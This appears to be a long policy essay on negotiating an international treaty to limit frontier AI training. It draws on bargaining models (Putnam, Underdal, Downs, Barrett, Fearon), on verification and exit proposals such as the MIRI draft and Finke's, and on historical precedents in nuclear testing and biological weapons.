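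Some leaders have shown this kind of concern. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. On September 21, 2026, 22 political leaders, including those of Canada, Germany and Australia, called for mandatory safety tests before companies release advanced models. But the statement was not binding, and the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Eight days later, executives of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, so companies evidently have access to presidents as well as legislators.

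Concern for national survival can also make leaders refuse a limit, because a leader who expects AI to decide future wars may see a halt as more dangerous than the technology. In November 2026, countries met in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. They agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and one campaign group called the result a "watered-down mandate" (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

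### Is a treaty harder to undo than a statute?

Scher and colleagues argue that their agreement would withstand short-term pressure to relax it, because amendments need a consensus of the Executive Council. Congress and the President can weaken a statute by themselves, but they would need China's consent to weaken this treaty's text. In the bargaining models, this makes China an additional veto player.

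A treaty isn't necessarily harder to undo than a statute, because a country that can't change a treaty can still leave it. Under the MIRI draft, a party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A US president who wants to end a limit on AI may find this easier if the limit is in a treaty than in a statute, because withdrawing from a treaty need not involve Congress.

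Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by attaching severe conditions to withdrawal. A departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would still face sanctions, and possibly military strikes, if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. Because the conditions would make it hard for the United States or China to leave, both would have a strong incentive to remove them before signing. Without them, either country could threaten to leave unless the other agreed to a higher limit. The other would then have to choose between a weaker treaty and none, much as New York's legislators did when Hochul demanded changes to the RAISE Act.

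The foreign veto would also make the treaty harder to strengthen. Its technical body could lower the compute limits, but the United States or China could veto the change. In an emergency, the body's director could lower them immediately, but only for 30 days unless both countries approved. If researchers found better training methods despite the ban, either country could keep the limit at 10^24 while models below it grew more dangerous. The treaty would then weaken without any change to its text, as the minimum wage did in the 1980s.

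A companion draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead gives power to a 15-member council that decides most questions by majority. No single country could then stop the council from lowering a limit or raising one. The United States and China might also refuse to join a body that could outvote them. The two drafts are based on the same view of the danger and set the same training limits, but their voting rules are very different.

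### The six-month pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. No legislature or foreign government had to approve the letter, so it is a small test of whether a simple demand can stay strict.

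The letter was still meant to attract signatures from people with different aims. The blogger Scott Alexander later called it a compromise that few of its signers fully backed. The demand for a six-month pause was short and simple, but it already contained much of the compromise, since people who wanted a halt of many years and people who wanted only time to write safety rules could both sign it. The letter also included no way to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. That would have become a problem if the laboratories had agreed to pause, but the major ones carried on.

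An open letter is only weak evidence about treaties, because its organizers usually want as many signatures as possible and have little reason to insist on details. But the more recent proposals also show a trade-off between broad support and detail. The red lines campaign has hundreds of prominent supporters and endorses no specific red line, while the MIRI draft, written by a small team whose members largely agree, is detailed enough to specify the number of chips. A treaty would need both the detail of the MIRI draft and the approval of many governments, which is harder than getting either one alone.

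### The case against a pause

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, has argued against a pause. The bargaining described so far suggests one reason to oppose it, which is that a pause could be diluted too. Campaigners can design a pause, but officials would decide how long it lasts, which systems it covers and who is exempt, and they would hear from the same companies that influenced the state laws. A pause might then stop cautious developers while exempting military projects, or end before anyone had made AI safer. It might also serve another purpose. Under Senator Sanders's proposed data center moratorium, for example, a company could keep training more powerful models in the centers it already has.

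Campaigning for a pause that is unlikely to be enacted also uses money and political contacts that a group could put toward audits or incident reporting, which have passed in at least one state. Legislators who reject the pause may also become suspicious of milder proposals from the same people. On the other hand, a demand for a pause could make mandatory audits look moderate. It isn't yet clear from the record of AI bills which effect is larger.

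Scher and colleagues partly answer the worry about a badly designed pause. They want a detailed text ready before leaders decide to act, so that governments don't have to invent one during a crisis. In the bargaining models, a sponsor who starts with a stricter draft often ends up with the same law, which gives some reason to doubt this plan. But the models assume that negotiators have time to make counteroffers. After a serious accident they might not, and the only complete draft could then have much more influence than in ordinary negotiations.

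## How does bargaining between states weaken a treaty?

A government that wants an AI treaty must agree on a text with other governments and then win approval for it at home, and either step can weaken the treaty. But a treaty can be stricter than a domestic law, because legislators may accept a strict rule once a rival country has promised to follow it too. Political scientists and economists have studied both effects since about 1980, mostly in negotiations over trade, weapons and pollution.

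### Two negotiations at once

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement with each other, and each then takes it home for ratification. Ratification here means any approval the deal needs in practice, such as a Senate vote or the cooperation of labor unions or the army. Nobody can change the text at home without reopening the talks, so people there have to choose between the agreement as written and no agreement, much as Oregon's voters had to choose between a school budget and the fallback.

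A country's win-set is the set of agreements that its negotiator could get approved at home. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make a deal more likely. But a negotiator with a large win-set tends to get a worse deal, because the other side knows the negotiator can concede more. A small win-set gives a negotiator a good reason to refuse concessions. During the Panama Canal talks, for example, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the new treaty.

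The size of a win-set, the range of deals that could be ratified at home, depends partly on what people expect to happen without a deal. A senator who thinks an AI race could end in disaster will accept a more intrusive treaty than a senator who expects the United States to win the race. Publicity can shrink a win-set if it draws in people who have little to lose if talks fail, which is one reason diplomats like secrecy. Campaigners for an AI treaty are counting on publicity to enlarge the win-set instead, which it might do if newly interested voters fear AI more than they distrust China.

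Putnam also argued that governments with fewer domestic constraints find it easier to reach agreements but have a weaker bargaining position. A Chinese negotiator can't claim as credibly as an American one that a hostile legislature rules out a concession. In talks with China, the United States would therefore have an advantage on whatever its senators cared about most. This could strengthen the treaty if they insisted on thorough inspections, or weaken its limits on training if they wanted to protect American companies.

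International talks can also produce policies that domestic bargaining could not. At a 1978 summit in Bonn, West Germany agreed to a stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, Japan promised new efforts to grow faster, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted these policies but had been losing the argument at home. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt publicly resisted the stimulus while privately favoring it. The governments kept almost all their promises, although American oil prices didn't reach world levels until October 1981.

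The Bonn deal worked because it offered each country something it could not legislate for itself, such as faster growth abroad. This gave some opponents a reason to change their votes without changing their opinions. A Chinese promise to stop training larger models would be similar, since Congress can't pass a law that binds Chinese companies in China. But Putnam doubts that foreign pressure would have been enough at Bonn without allies inside each government. An AI treaty would probably need such allies in both Washington and Beijing.

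### When can a treaty be stricter than a statute?

Suppose again that an AI rule can range from 0 (no rule) to 10 (a complete ban), and that neither of two rival countries has a rule yet. When the home country acts alone, its pivotal voter wants a rule of 2 and will accept a statute as strict as 4. If a treaty would bind the rival as well, the voter worries less about falling behind, and so wants a 4 and will accept up to 8.

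The rival also has a maximum strictness it will accept. If that maximum is 5, the two countries can agree on a treaty at 5, which is stricter than the statute. If it is 3, the treaty can't go above 3 and is weaker than the statute, even though the home country would have approved an 8.

A treaty between the home country and its rival can be only as strict as the less willing of the two will approve. It can therefore be stricter than a domestic statute only if both countries would approve a treaty stricter than any statute the home country would pass alone. If the treaty needs other countries as well, each of them must also be willing to approve one that strict.

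| Strictest statute (*S*) | Home limit for a treaty (*H*) | Rival's limit (*R*) | Strictest treaty | Compared with the statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | Stricter |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 | Weaker |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | Stricter |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 | Equal |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | Weaker |

In the fourth row, the rival's promise doesn't reassure anyone at home, perhaps because voters expect the rival to cheat. The last row could describe the United States, where a statute usually depends on the 60th senator's vote and a treaty on the 67th's. If the 67th senator accepts nothing stricter than a 3 even when the rival is bound, the Senate will approve a weaker treaty than the statute it would have passed. A congressional-executive agreement, which needs 60 votes, would avoid this problem.

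These figures are upper limits, and a real treaty could easily fall below them. A rival that accepts up to 5 would most prefer 2.5, and might get close to that if it made the final offer. Neither government would know the other's limit, and each would have a reason to understate its own. According to Putnam, the negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged politics in the other countries.

A stricter text doesn't always reduce risk more, because a treaty with a strictness of 3 that binds two countries may do more good than a statute at 4 that binds one. The home country could also sign the treaty and add a stricter statute. But once a rule at 3 is in force, a pivotal voter who prefers a strictness of 2 for purely domestic rules will block any increase. The treaty could therefore leave the country with a weaker rule than it would have adopted alone.

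### The least enthusiastic country

The political scientist Arild Underdal had reached a similar conclusion in a 1980 book on fisheries in the northeast Atlantic. Hovi and Sprinz explain his reasoning in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006). Underdal assumed that an agreement needs the consent of every important party, that governments pursue their own interests rationally, and that they judge each proposal only on its merits. Under these assumptions, cooperation extends only to "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Underdal later added that only a pivotal party, one the agreement can't do without, can limit an agreement in this way. The United States and China would both be pivotal to an AI treaty, while a country with few AI chips probably would not.

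Governments can sometimes use compensation to win a reluctant government's agreement. In the 1980s the European Community needed unanimity to limit pollution from large power plants, and Britain was the least willing member. The other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain was isolated, and it then made concessions. Governments negotiating an AI treaty could similarly offer a hesitant government money, chips or access to AI services.

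A treaty can also let members decide some questions by majority vote, though governments rarely make full use of this option. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of environmental regimes in which 47 percent of the formal decision rules required unanimity or consensus, but members decided that way in 79 percent of cases.

Even when a treaty needs unanimous agreement, the order of votes can change which limit passes. Suppose two countries both prefer a limit of 3 or a stricter limit of 5 to no limit, but one likes 5 best and the other likes 3 best. If they vote on the 5 first, the country that wants the 3 can reject it, knowing that the other will then accept the 3. The country that wants the 5 can get it in the same way if they vote on the 3 first. This tactic works only if nobody can bring a rejected proposal back for another vote.

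Unanimity favors the least enthusiastic country only until a treaty is in force. After that, a member that wanted the strict limit can veto attempts to relax it, as long as the existing limit continues when members disagree. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of United Nations sanctions on Iraq. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked the sanctions in 1990, but afterwards any of them could keep the sanctions in place. The veto protects a strict AI treaty only if members who dislike the limit can't easily leave.

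### Why high compliance can mislead

Governments comply with most of their treaties, often without any serious threat of punishment. Some scholars concluded from this that enforcement matters little, and that most violations result from unclear texts, limited resources or unexpected changes. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that governments choose which treaties to sign. Governments that can't enforce a demanding treaty may sign an easy one instead, and comply with it because it requires little of them.

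Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how much it changes states' behavior compared with having no treaty. Compliance with a shallow treaty is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with a deep one. SALT II, a US-Soviet arms treaty, allowed the two countries' total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

One example of the need for enforcement involves two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff and could agree to reduce it. As the agreed reduction grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. If one country cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a time. A suspension of two periods is enough to protect a 5 percent reduction, but even a permanent suspension can't protect a reduction of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the assumptions of the example, but the cheater must always lose more from the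 punishment than it gains from cheating.

That condition is hard to meet for a halt in AI development. A government that secretly built a much more powerful system might gain what it considered a decisive lead, and suspending the treaty afterwards would not take that lead away. Inspectors would have to detect a violation while the other members still had time to respond. But Downs and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation can deepen with little enforcement if cheating becomes less attractive. If leaders came to believe, as MIRI does, that nobody could control superintelligence, they would have less reason to build it in secret.

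### How many countries will join?

Each country does best when others restrain themselves and it does not. No international authority can force a country to join a treaty, and members can usually leave, so an agreement lasts only if no member would gain by leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modeled such agreements and found that when many countries share a resource, they can achieve little more than they would without cooperating.

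Suppose that restraint costs a country 10 and gives each of ten countries, including itself, a benefit of 4. If all ten cooperate, each gains 30 (ten benefits of 4, minus the cost of 10). If only three cooperate, each of them gains 2, while each outsider gains 12. A fourth country would gain only 6 by joining, compared with 12 outside, so it stays out. The three members stay in because if one left, the other two would lose by continuing and would stop, leaving all three with nothing. The agreement lasts, but the ten countries together gain 90 instead of the 300 they would gain if all cooperated.

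Barrett (1998) found in *A Theory of International Co-operation* that even three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can sustain it on others. Cooperation on AI is easier than on climate change in one respect, because only a few countries can train the most powerful models. Countries also have less opportunity to benefit from others' restraint, because if a single major outsider could develop superintelligence, the benefit of everyone else's halt might not last long. But every country capable of developing it could then demand concessions for joining, since the halt would depend on its participation.

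Adding members can weaken a treaty if all of them must follow the same rule. Suppose four countries would accept limits with a strictness of up to 8, 6, 5 and 2. Their common limit can be no stricter than 2, and a fifth country that accepts at most 1 would weaken it further. Downs and colleagues mention restricting membership to states that will rarely need to break the rules, because those states could set and enforce stricter ones. They leave open whether governments have to choose between a demanding treaty and one with many members.

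Michael Gilligan argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that this conflict arises only when every member must adopt the same policy. If the four countries can take on different duties, they can keep their limits of 8, 6, 5 and 2, which average 5.25. A fifth country with a limit of 1 would add a little restraint without changing the other four limits.

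This reply works best when the limits a country will accept don't depend on what other countries do. In the worked example, the home country accepts an 8 only because the treaty binds its rival. If the rival owed only a 2, the home voter might go back to accepting no more than 4. Companies might also move their training to the country with the weakest limit. The United States and China would therefore probably need similar limits, but other duties could vary. Countries that make AI chips could report their sales, countries with large data centers could admit inspectors, and the rest could promise not to host large unregistered centers.

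### Why a lasting treaty can take longer to agree

People who want an AI treaty usually want it to last. James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that when governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have more to lose by cheating, which makes an agreement easier to enforce. But they also have more to gain from better terms, so each has a stronger incentive to hold out for them.

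Suppose a country would gain 1 point a year more from one version of a treaty than from another, and loses 3 points for each year without an agreement. If the treaty will last two years, the better version is worth only 2 points more, so holding out for even one year would be a mistake. If it will last 20 years, the better version is worth 20 points more, so the country could hold out for six years and still gain overall.

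A halt lasting decades, as in the MIRI draft, would therefore give the United States and China strong reasons to fight over every detail, while a short halt should be easier to agree on. Delay also changes the talks, because companies keep training models in the meantime. A government that expects its companies to pull ahead may be happy to wait, while one that fears losing control of AI may accept a weaker treaty to get it sooner.

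### Thresholds, exemptions and research

An AI treaty would probably limit the computation used in training, because inspectors can measure it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat computation as a rough proxy for danger. They suggest that an ideal agreement might require developers to argue convincingly that a system is safe, but researchers don't yet know enough about AI safety for this to work. Using a proxy gives negotiators room to bargain, because a delegation that wants a higher limit can truthfully say that nobody knows exactly how much computation makes a system dangerous.

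Negotiators would also have to decide which chips and data centers to cover. Exempting ordinary computers and small facilities would save inspectors a lot of work, but too narrow a definition could leave out some facilities that matter. A delegation could use these definitions to weaken the treaty considerably without changing the headline limit.

Military exemptions may be the hardest to resist. Defense ministries strongly influence arms negotiations, and neither side wants foreign inspectors in its military data centers. But the same chips can train both civilian and military models. If a treaty exempts military centers entirely, inspectors can't account for all of a country's computing power, which makes the civilian limits less reassuring. A narrower exemption could let inspectors check how much computation a military center uses without seeing what the computation is for.

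Negotiators might drop limits on research to make the treaty easier to sign, because these limits would affect many more people than limits on giant data centers and, in the United States, could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The limit on computation would then weaken as training methods improved, which is why the MIRI draft restricts such research. A halt would probably slow this progress, since researchers could no longer test new methods on the largest models, but how much is hard to say.

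### Inspection

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months:

- security features built into the chips, which could record how developers use them
- devices that monitor data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
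- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Once fully developed, each method could provide separate evidence that a country is complying, and together they would make up for one another's weaknesses. Governments could start soonest with the methods that rely on people. The technical methods still need substantial research and testing, although Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to address every problem they identified.

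Scher and Thiergart likewise expect most technical methods to need years of research, but they point out that inspectors with physical access can often do the same work. For example, inspectors could count the chips in a data center and install cameras to confirm that the chips stay there. A treaty signed soon would therefore require more intrusive visits than one signed after better equipment is ready.

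An obvious compromise is for governments to accept the limits now and postpone inspections until the verification equipment is ready. Until then, the treaty would depend largely on trust and espionage. Funding the equipment before talks begin could prevent this, because a senator or a Chinese official who would refuse to admit foreign inspectors might accept a device that reveals much less.

Some restrictions on inspectors would improve the treaty. Baker and colleagues warn that badly designed verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. They recommend limiting verification to large-scale computing and using methods that confirm a claim without revealing the underlying model or data. Negotiators who ask for such protections are not necessarily trying to weaken the treaty, although those who are could use the same arguments.

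### Enforcement and entry into force

Penalties are easy to leave out of a treaty because every government can imagine being accused of breaking it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, analyzes a treaty among China and the NATO countries that limits training computation. Finke assumes its members would comply mainly to protect their reputations, since breaking the treaty would do them little other harm. If Downs and colleagues are right, a treaty enforced solely by concern for reputation could require only modest changes in its members' behavior, unless leaders saw little to gain from cheating.

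Some researchers have proposed giving members shared technical control over one another's AI chips, so that any of them could stop a country that broke the rules. This would be a much stronger penalty, but it would let one government disrupt another's economy over a false alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. That would make abuse less likely, but an accused government's allies could delay or prevent the response if they were among those parties.

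The clause on entry into force can weaken an otherwise strict treaty. If the treaty takes effect only after both the United States and China ratify it, neither has to stop developing advanced AI while the other continues. If ten other countries must also ratify it, each of them can delay it or ask for something in return. With a low requirement, the treaty would take effect sooner but might bind only countries that weren't going to build advanced AI anyway.

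### How the treaty ends

A treaty needs some way to relax its limits once AI becomes safe to develop, or governments may be reluctant to sign it. Earlier agreements offer little guidance. Finke examined the exit terms of eight arms control and environmental agreements and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. The terms mainly dealt with single members that wanted to leave.

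Finke looks for a condition that reflects the true level of risk, is easy to verify, leaves governments enough freedom and has worked before. No condition does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't reflect whether AI has become safe. A panel of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments may not want to let outsiders decide. Companies would also have a strong incentive to satisfy the wording of any condition, whether or not their systems had become safer.

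Finke proposes a five-year treaty, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members still couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

A five-year treaty is easier to sign than one of unlimited length, for the reason Fearon gives. But like an expiry date in a statute, the time limit helps those who want weaker rules, because after five years they could demand them in exchange for an extension.

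Finke would also let a member withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, compared with 12 months in the MIRI draft. Companies have built a large AI data center in about four months, so the shorter notice period would let members respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. About 28 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

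A short notice period makes the treaty easier to join but gives the other members little time to persuade a departing government to stay or to prepare for what it might build. It also makes threatening to leave a more effective way to demand looser limits. But Finke warns that members with too little freedom to leave may break the treaty instead.

### The sceptics' case

Some critics think the United States should not negotiate binding limits at all. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that authoritarian governments would never honor them, so the United States would restrain its own companies while China caught up or moved ahead. McBride and Thierer accept that talks about AI safety can be useful, but think American leadership in AI does more for global safety than a treaty would.

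McBride and Thierer also doubt that inspectors could verify compliance with an AI treaty. Nuclear treaties have a clear aim and concern materials that are hard to obtain. Checking an AI system could require deep access to its model, data and code, which companies and governments are unlikely to allow. Countries also disagree about what a "safe" or "aligned" system is, so an AI treaty might have no clear goal to enforce.

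The objection about goals applies more to agreements on values than to a limit on computation. The United States and China could count computing operations without agreeing on free speech or democracy. They might still disagree about whether the limit prevents any real danger, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule achieves its purpose.

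McBride and Thierer are partly right about inspection for now, because the methods that would best protect secrets aren't ready. But governments have accepted intrusive checks when they were frightened enough. Baker and colleagues point to the aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite their rivalry. They add that each side may limit itself only if it can verify what the other is doing. Distrust between rivals is therefore a reason to demand strong inspections. It rules out a treaty only if neither side will accept them.

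Both democratic and authoritarian governments may cheat on a treaty. In the model that Downs and colleagues use, any government cheats when the gain exceeds the punishment, and democracies have broken or abandoned treaties in practice. However, cheating is harder to detect in a closed political system, because journalists and whistleblowers have less protection.

Losing its lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months, is a real drawback for the United States. Scher and Thiergart accept that the United States might not need an international agreement if export controls and strong security preserved its lead. The federal government could then control the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least in the short term. A seven-month lead would leave little time to do so.

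Much of this disagreement is about the danger itself. Someone who mainly fears that China will build the most powerful AI first will see a treaty that slows the United States as a bad bargain. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape any government's control will care less about who is ahead. In January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic restricted Mythos, McBride and Thierer wrote that fears of AI helping to create weapons of mass destruction were overblown and that they expected AI to strengthen American cyber defenses.

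### Implementation in China

China might not comply with a treaty it signed, even if its leaders meant to. Some treaty proposals rely on national regulators that are independent of politicians, which China lacks. Its agencies answer to the Communist Party, so a company with powerful supporters could press them to be lenient.

Local governments could also resist an AI treaty. The central government judges local officials partly on economic growth, and a successful AI company brings investment and prestige to its region. During a campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in some industrial provinces under-reported emissions and delayed enforcement until the central government sent its own inspectors.

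Putnam distinguishes between a government that breaks a promise by choice and one that can't keep it, and he calls the second case involuntary defection. He was thinking mainly of failed ratification, but local resistance could also prevent a government from keeping its promise. American officials would find it hard to tell involuntary defection from a deliberate breach. If they discovered an undeclared project in a Chinese province, they might assume that Beijing had approved it.

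Central control can also help a treaty, because if China's leaders decide that compliance matters, they can overrule local officials and companies more easily than an American president can. China's civil nuclear industry is a precedent. International inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies within Party-led ministries, and by most accounts the arrangement has been a success. A treaty designed for China could therefore make the central government directly responsible for compliance and give international inspectors regular access, without requiring an independent Chinese regulator.

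China's willingness to comply could also change. While China depends on foreign chips, other members can reward compliance with access to them and threaten to withdraw that access. The reward will lose value as Chinese manufacturers improve, so a treaty that relied on it would later need other incentives.

American politics could prevent compliance too. Congress might approve a treaty and then refuse to fund the inspectors, or pass an implementing law with exemptions that the Chinese negotiators never accepted. Putnam notes that other countries are warier of dealing with the United States because agreements are hard to get through Congress. China might therefore refuse to stop any training until Congress passed the implementing law.

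## What happened to earlier treaties and moratoriums?

Governments have used treaties to restrict dangerous technologies before. Some of these agreements worked well, but under at least one, a government secretly expanded the program it had promised to end. Nuclear tests, biological weapons, chemical weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and commercial whaling are useful comparisons for AI. In each case, someone first called for a complete or near-complete halt, and historians know fairly well what resulted.

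These five cases are all famous and well documented, and each produced an agreement, so they are not a random sample. A fuller list would include failures such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. The five cases are therefore better evidence of how agreements change than of how often governments reach them.

### Nuclear testing

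The Soviet Union first proposed a test ban in May 1955, as part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, treat the offer as propaganda because the United States was never going to leave its bases in Europe. But the public did want a ban. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb had exploded at Bikini atoll with almost twice the expected force, and the fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

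President Eisenhower endorsed a nuclear test ban in 1957 but insisted on international inspections, which Soviet leaders thought the West would use for spying. American generals and weapons scientists feared that the Soviets would cheat. In 1958 an international conference of experts concluded that monitoring stations, backed by inspections when needed, could verify a complete ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing while they negotiated.

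That voluntary halt lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed the same month, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept two or three inspections under a nuclear test ban, but the United States wanted more. In July 1963 he withdrew the offer and proposed leaving underground tests out of the ban. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, this removed the need for inspectors on Soviet soil. Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

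President Kennedy also had to bargain at home. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, he promised an aggressive program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate then approved the treaty 80 to 19.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France tested above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. It did little to slow weapons development, as testing moved underground. According to the United Nations, 75 percent of all Cold War tests were underground. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty also reduced public pressure for a complete ban by ending the most visible part of the problem. An AI treaty could have a similar effect if it stopped public accidents but left military development alone.

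In 1988 six countries proposed extending the treaty to underground tests. Any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and at a conference in January 1991 the United States made clear it would block the change. The MIRI draft would give the United States and China a similar power to block lower compute limits.

### The complete test ban and the Senate

In 1996 the UN General Assembly endorsed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a complete ban on nuclear tests, by 158 votes to 3, but the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine of those ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification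 in 2023. The treaty has 179 parties, but any one of the nine can keep it from taking effect.

President Clinton sent the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to the Senate in 1997, and Jesse Helms, the chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, held it up for two years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, when Democrats threatened to disrupt other business, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered 18 hours of debate followed by a vote, confident that he already had the votes to defeat the treaty. Democrats could accept or wait for the next Congress, and they accepted.

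Under the deal, each party's leaders could propose only one amendment, so the White House had little room to write conditions that might have satisfied doubtful senators. Sixty-two senators later said they would prefer to delay the vote. But postponing it required the consent of all 100, and a small group of conservatives refused. On October 13, 1999, the treaty received 48 votes, 19 fewer than it needed.

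Clinton had also offered six safeguards as concessions, including continued weapons research and a promise to consider withdrawing if the military could no longer vouch for an important weapon without testing it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on those terms, but only four Republicans voted for it.

In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a finished text that senators had little chance to amend. Supporters of an AI treaty may hope that a finished text would prevent senators from weakening it, but the Senate could still reject it.

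### The testing moratoriums

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and after the Senate vote Clinton promised to continue the moratorium. Russia, China, Britain and France have also stopped openly testing. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades. North Korea carried out the latest in 2017.

This restraint looked less secure in 2026. President Trump had threatened in late 2025 to resume nuclear testing and accused Russia and China of testing secretly. According to TRT World's *Fresh US nuclear tests may unleash dangerous 'domino effect'*, American officials say that China set off a small underground explosion in 2020 and that Russia has carried out low-yield blasts. Both countries deny this. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball said in September that the administration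 had taken no active steps toward a nuclear test that year but was probably still exploring its options. On September 30, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

If the complete ban were in force, a country that suspected such a test could request an inspection. Without inspections, the accusations are hard to settle. Monitoring stations around the world can detect larger explosions, and witnesses who supported the treaty told the Senate in 1999 that tests small enough to escape detection had little military value.

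The nuclear test moratoriums are the best evidence that countries can stop a dangerous activity for decades without a treaty in force. But the major powers stopped only after they had tested extensively, and they kept their weapons. The halt in the MIRI draft would similarly let companies keep using the models they already have. But the United States also had a substitute for test explosions, and by 1999 it was spending $4.5 billion a year to maintain its arsenal without them. AI developers have no comparable substitute for training a more powerful model.

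### Biological weapons

In the late 1960s Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons, with international investigations if a country complained that another had used them. President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union, which had wanted to ban biological and chemical weapons together, agreed in 1971 to treat them separately. The two superpowers then settled on a text without Britain's investigation procedure. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

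The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Its wording is about as strict as a treaty's can be, but negotiators weakened it by leaving out the means to check compliance. American officials could accept that omission partly because they saw little military use for germ weapons in a country with nuclear ones. The United States had already given up its program, so the treaty required little more of it.

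The Soviet Union signed and ratified the convention, then expanded its own program. It created a supposedly civilian organization, Biopreparat, as cover, and the program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the program until 1992. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspectors would have made the program harder to hide, even if they missed some laboratories, and might have eased that suspicion.

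Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol on compliance in 1995. By early 2001 the draft was still full of alternative wordings in square brackets, so the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, wrote a compromise text. Speakers for more than 50 countries supported using it as the basis for a final agreement. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States rejected the text on July 25.

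The United States objected that the biological weapons protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would endanger national security and confidential business information, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). Inspections strong enough to improve verification would have increased those dangers. Inspections of AI would face the same problem until the methods that protect secrets are ready.

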